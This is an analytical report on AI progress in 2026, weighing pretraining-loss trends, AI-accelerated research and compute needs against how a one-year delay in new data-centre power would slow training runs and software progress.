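During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers track its progress by its loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to about 47% for the later model.

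METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in November 2026 that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The rate rose from 0.022 to 0.156 a year (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the old rate, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years instead of about one.

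This acceleration is weak evidence that software can replace compute, because OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once using spare compute. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year.

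The data has weaknesses too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have hidden earlier progress but can't explain a break in February 2026.

Loss also misses gains from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Three OpenAI models had almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

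| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but still scored below o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of its own index nearly doubled starting in April 2024, while the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. Companies made fast progress without much larger pretraining runs, though reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing.

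### Do the best ideas need large computers?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable algorithmic improvements need large amounts of computing to discover and test. If so, a power shortage could slow algorithmic progress, which it would hardly do if researchers could find every improvement on a few chips.

Josephson's team added known improvements to a small language model with 165 million parameters and measured how much computing each saved. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no computing at this size, although it became important in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances whose benefits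 depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

That percentage depends heavily on the transformer and its derivatives, which made up nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found. The team also classified advances partly from earlier papers, because it didn't test them on models of several sizes.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s. But 500 H100s need less than 1 MW, including cooling, so a power shortage would limit how many such experiments a company could run at once rather than prevent any one of them.

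Smaller companies can also find ways to use much less computing. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computing, for about $500,000. However, Magic was matching an existing model, and an idea that works at that size may not improve the largest models.

### AI researchers need chips too

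AI now does part of the research, which could make progress less dependent on new data centers. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

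The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

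METR's finding about training compute also leaves out the computing used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would buy more computing to test their ideas. Counting that extra computing brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

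Doubling both research compute and labour doubles the rate of progress. If research compute stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies the rate by only 1.46 (2^0.55), and doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to value compute highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep coding agents for three months. In Tadepalli's model, those losses would slow software progress by 15% and 25% respectively. The answers imply that the agents speed up research by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

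AI labour also runs on chips. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. At that rate, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million of AI in a year of 250 working days. That equals the annual revenue from 50 to 60 MW of computing, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $10 to 12 billion per gigawatt. This is affordable today, but if usage keeps growing this quickly, a power shortage will limit the supply of AI labour as well as the experiments it can run.

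### A one-year delay in new power

Suppose a company can devote 1 GW to a three-month training run at the end of 2026. By the LessWrong commenter's conversion, that gives 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Without a delay, its power grows 1.86-fold a year and computing per watt 1.4-fold, so the largest possible run grows 2.6-fold. Now suppose no new power arrives in 2027 and growth then resumes at the old rate:

| Largest run, in 10²⁷ FLOP | No delay | Delay, with new chips in the old halls | Delay, with old chips kept |
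|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| End of 2027 | 11 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| End of 2028 | 29 | 16 | 11 |

If the company replaces its old chips, its largest run is 46% smaller than it would have been without the delay, or about eight months behind. If it keeps them, it is a year behind. Replacing them would be expensive, but the company would need somewhere to install the chips meant for the delayed sites.

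Better software shortens the setback. If each year it triples what a unit of computing can achieve, effective computing grows by a factor of 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 a year. Making up a 1.86-fold shortfall then takes ln 1.86 ÷ ln 7.8 = 0.30 years, or about four months. With the old chips, it takes about six months.

But the delay would also leave less computing for experiments. If research compute fell short by the same proportion and labour stayed the same, Tadepalli's model gives these results:

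| | New chips in the old halls | Old chips kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress in 2028, compared with no delay | 24% slower | 35% slower |
| Setback at the end of 2027 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Setback at the end of 2028 | 6 months | 9 months |

The setback keeps growing after construction resumes, because the company still has less research compute than it would have had. It could shrink the setback by diverting chips from customers, which would reduce its revenue, or by outbidding smaller rivals for chips, which would mean paying higher prices. A delay that affected only one company's sites would be easier to make up than one that affected the whole industry.

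### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI companies could add power. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

| | Expected in 2024 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US power capacity for AI | About 30 GW by 2030 | Roughly 34 GW |
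| Largest campus | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | More than 1.2 GW of IT power |
| Largest training run | About 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, on the fourfold trend | Perhaps 10²⁷ FLOP, by an outside estimate |

US capacity thus reached the level expected for 2030 about four years early. Training runs may have stayed on trend, but the outside estimate comes from the same LessWrong commenter and covers only the largest models, Anthropic's Mythos and one OpenAI called Spud. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic, at least, reached the frontier with much less compute than outsiders assumed.

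### Will computing limits or AI research win?

Forecasters who expect a slowdown say companies can't keep multiplying their computing at recent rates. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who considers it unrealistic to release a model with a hundred times more training compute every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the same increase would take almost five years. Even that pace would cost trillions of dollars a year by 2028, so growth in computing will probably slow before 2030 unless AI revenue grows enormously.

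*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the recent trend in training compute would last only until the first 1 GW campuses opened in 2026. It also treats the gains from reinforcement learning as partly a one-time boost that came from companies raising their spending on it to the level of pretraining. Progress sped up in 2026, which is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but companies have had little time to train models on the new campuses.

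Other forecasters expect AI-led research to advance AI quickly despite these limits. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. OpenAI thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion.

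Earlier estimates implied slower progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated earlier in 2026 that AI had made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because research also needs experiments and training compute. METR's later finding suggests that this estimate was too low for Anthropic. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa published a model that predicted 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

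Progress in 2027 will depend mainly on computers that are already running or nearly finished, so new power delays would have little effect that year. On Cotra's extrapolation, AI could reach superintelligence before a site planned today received any electricity. On Kwa's timeline, companies would open several more generations of data centers before then, and a lasting power shortage would slow their experiments and training runs for years.
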